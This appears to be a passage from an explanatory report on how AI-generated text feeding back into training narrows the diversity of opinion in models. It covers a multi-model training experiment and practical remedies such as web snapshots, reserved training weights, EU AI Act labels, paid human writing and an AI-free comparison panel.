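Developers could divide the data among several models instead of changing what one model learns. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with small language models and Wikipedia text. They split the same amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model. After training, each copy generated new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the copies and repeated the process for ten rounds. They scored the models by their average error in predicting the original human text.

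The best number of models rose with the number of rounds. A single model trained on everything had the best average score only over the first two or three rounds. Over all ten rounds, four models did best. For a larger version of the model, with 350 million parameters, the best number was 16, the most tested. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round improved the scores, especially for the single model, but hardly changed the best number of models.

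Hodel and West think that text can still be informative for one model after another has nothing more to learn from it. Each of the 16 models also trained on only a sixteenth of the text, and less training does less damage once the text has deteriorated. They accept that the reduced training contributes to the difference, but in further tests they found that no single factor explained all of it.

The experiment measured prediction, not range of opinion, and its models did not represent real communities, because the data was divided at random. It also used beam search, which had made GPT-2 more repetitive in Taori and Hashimoto's test. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that the model that scores best today is the best choice over many rounds.

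Having many companies does not guarantee this kind of variety, since different companies' models already tend to share errors and slants.

### What a developer could do in practice

No experiment has tested the following measures in a full opinion loop, so the case for them rests on the models above and on how each would change the training data.

#### Dated snapshots

Saving dated copies of the web preserves the original wording of a text and proves that it existed before a particular model. Storage is cheap. At about four bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 take up 60 terabytes as plain text, which fits on three large hard drives. Handling copyright claims and requests to delete personal data probably costs more.

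Snapshots of the web are still worth taking even though it now contains AI text. A copy from 2026 reflects the influence of current models but not that of a model released in 2030. Snapshots fail if the developer gives them little weight or has a model rewrite them, and they can't cover questions that arise later.

#### Minimum weights

A developer can reserve a fixed share of every training run for independent text. This is the only measure here that sets training weight directly, and it prevents a growing archive from diluting the independent text. It uses computing time that could otherwise go to newer material. The best share depends on how scarce the independent text is.

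The reserve should take account of who wrote the text as well as how much there is. If a group makes up 25% of the population but only 5% of the reserved text, each of its texts must count about 6.3 times as much as anyone else's to reach 25% of the weight. Surveys can supply the population figures. Even correct shares don't guarantee an accurate result if one group uses the AI much more than another, as the work on updating speed shows.

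A reserve does harm if the text in it isn't independent, because the developer then deliberately repeats AI-influenced text, believing it to be independent human opinion. Post-training can also undo the reserve's effect, unless the developer uses a method that matches the distribution of human answers.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps such a promise. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though those that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains and the amount of text in broad ranges, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens. The template doesn't cover how often the developer repeated each source, so a company could comply fully without revealing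 any source's training weight.

#### Labels on AI text

Labels would let developers separate AI-generated text from human text without relying on detectors. From August 2026, the AI Act requires providers of newly released systems to add machine-readable marks to generated text, images, audio and video. Providers have to build and maintain the marking, and developers have to keep the marks when they extract text from web pages.

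The Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning of what the user entered. A button that polishes a post may not qualify, because when models edited contested posts, they switched some to the opposite side, which is clearly a substantial change. A provider can't tell in advance which edits will reverse a post's position.

A separate rule requires organisations to disclose AI text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. It does not apply to people who use AI privately, or to text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, so it does not cover most ordinary posts.

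Marks in text are also fragile. They are often statistical patterns in word choice, which weaken when someone paraphrases the text. People can also run openly available models without any marking. Like detectors, labels miss arguments that people took from a chatbot and restated, so a developer who treats all unlabelled text as independent may be overconfident.

#### Paying people to write without AI

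Paid collection can cover new questions and people who rarely write in public, which snapshots can't, but it is expensive per word. If an hour of supervised writing costs $50 and produces 600 words, a million words cost about $83,000 and a billion cost about $83 million. A developer could afford enough for post-training or a heavily weighted reserve, but not enough to match the volume of web text.

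Supervision guarantees only that participants write their own words, since they may still repeat arguments they got from a chatbot. The developer could reduce this problem by collecting views on a question soon after it arises, before many people have consulted an AI about it.

Paying participants more for unusual views, as a developer might do in response to the simulation by Castro and colleagues, would give them a reason to invent such views. Recruiting people from different regions, occupations and religions, and paying them all the same, is less precise but harder to exploit.

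#### An AI-free panel as a test set

A developer could also recruit a panel of people who avoid AI, record their opinions and never train the model on them. The panel wouldn't give independent sources any weight, but the developer could detect when those sources have lost weight by comparing the range of opinion in the model's answers with the range in the panel's.

People who already avoid AI probably differ from everyone else in other ways, so a better design would recruit 1,200 people at random and pay a randomly chosen half to avoid chatbots for a year. Paying those 600 people $20 a month would cost $144,000, plus the cost of the interviews. Comparing the two groups would give an estimate of how much a year of direct use changes opinion. This would also help with the hardest problem in using old text, distinguishing a genuine change of mind from the influence of AI.

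A panel of 600 people can detect only large losses. For a view held by 10% of people, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. A view held by 2% would have only about 12 holders on the panel, and measuring its share to within half a point would take about 3,000 people.

The panel becomes less useful over time. Its members pick up chatbots' views second-hand, so the measured difference can shrink even as the influence grows. Some will drop out or break the rule. If the developer adjusts the model until it matches the panel on the questions asked, it may still differ from the panel on other questions, so each wave of interviews needs some new questions.
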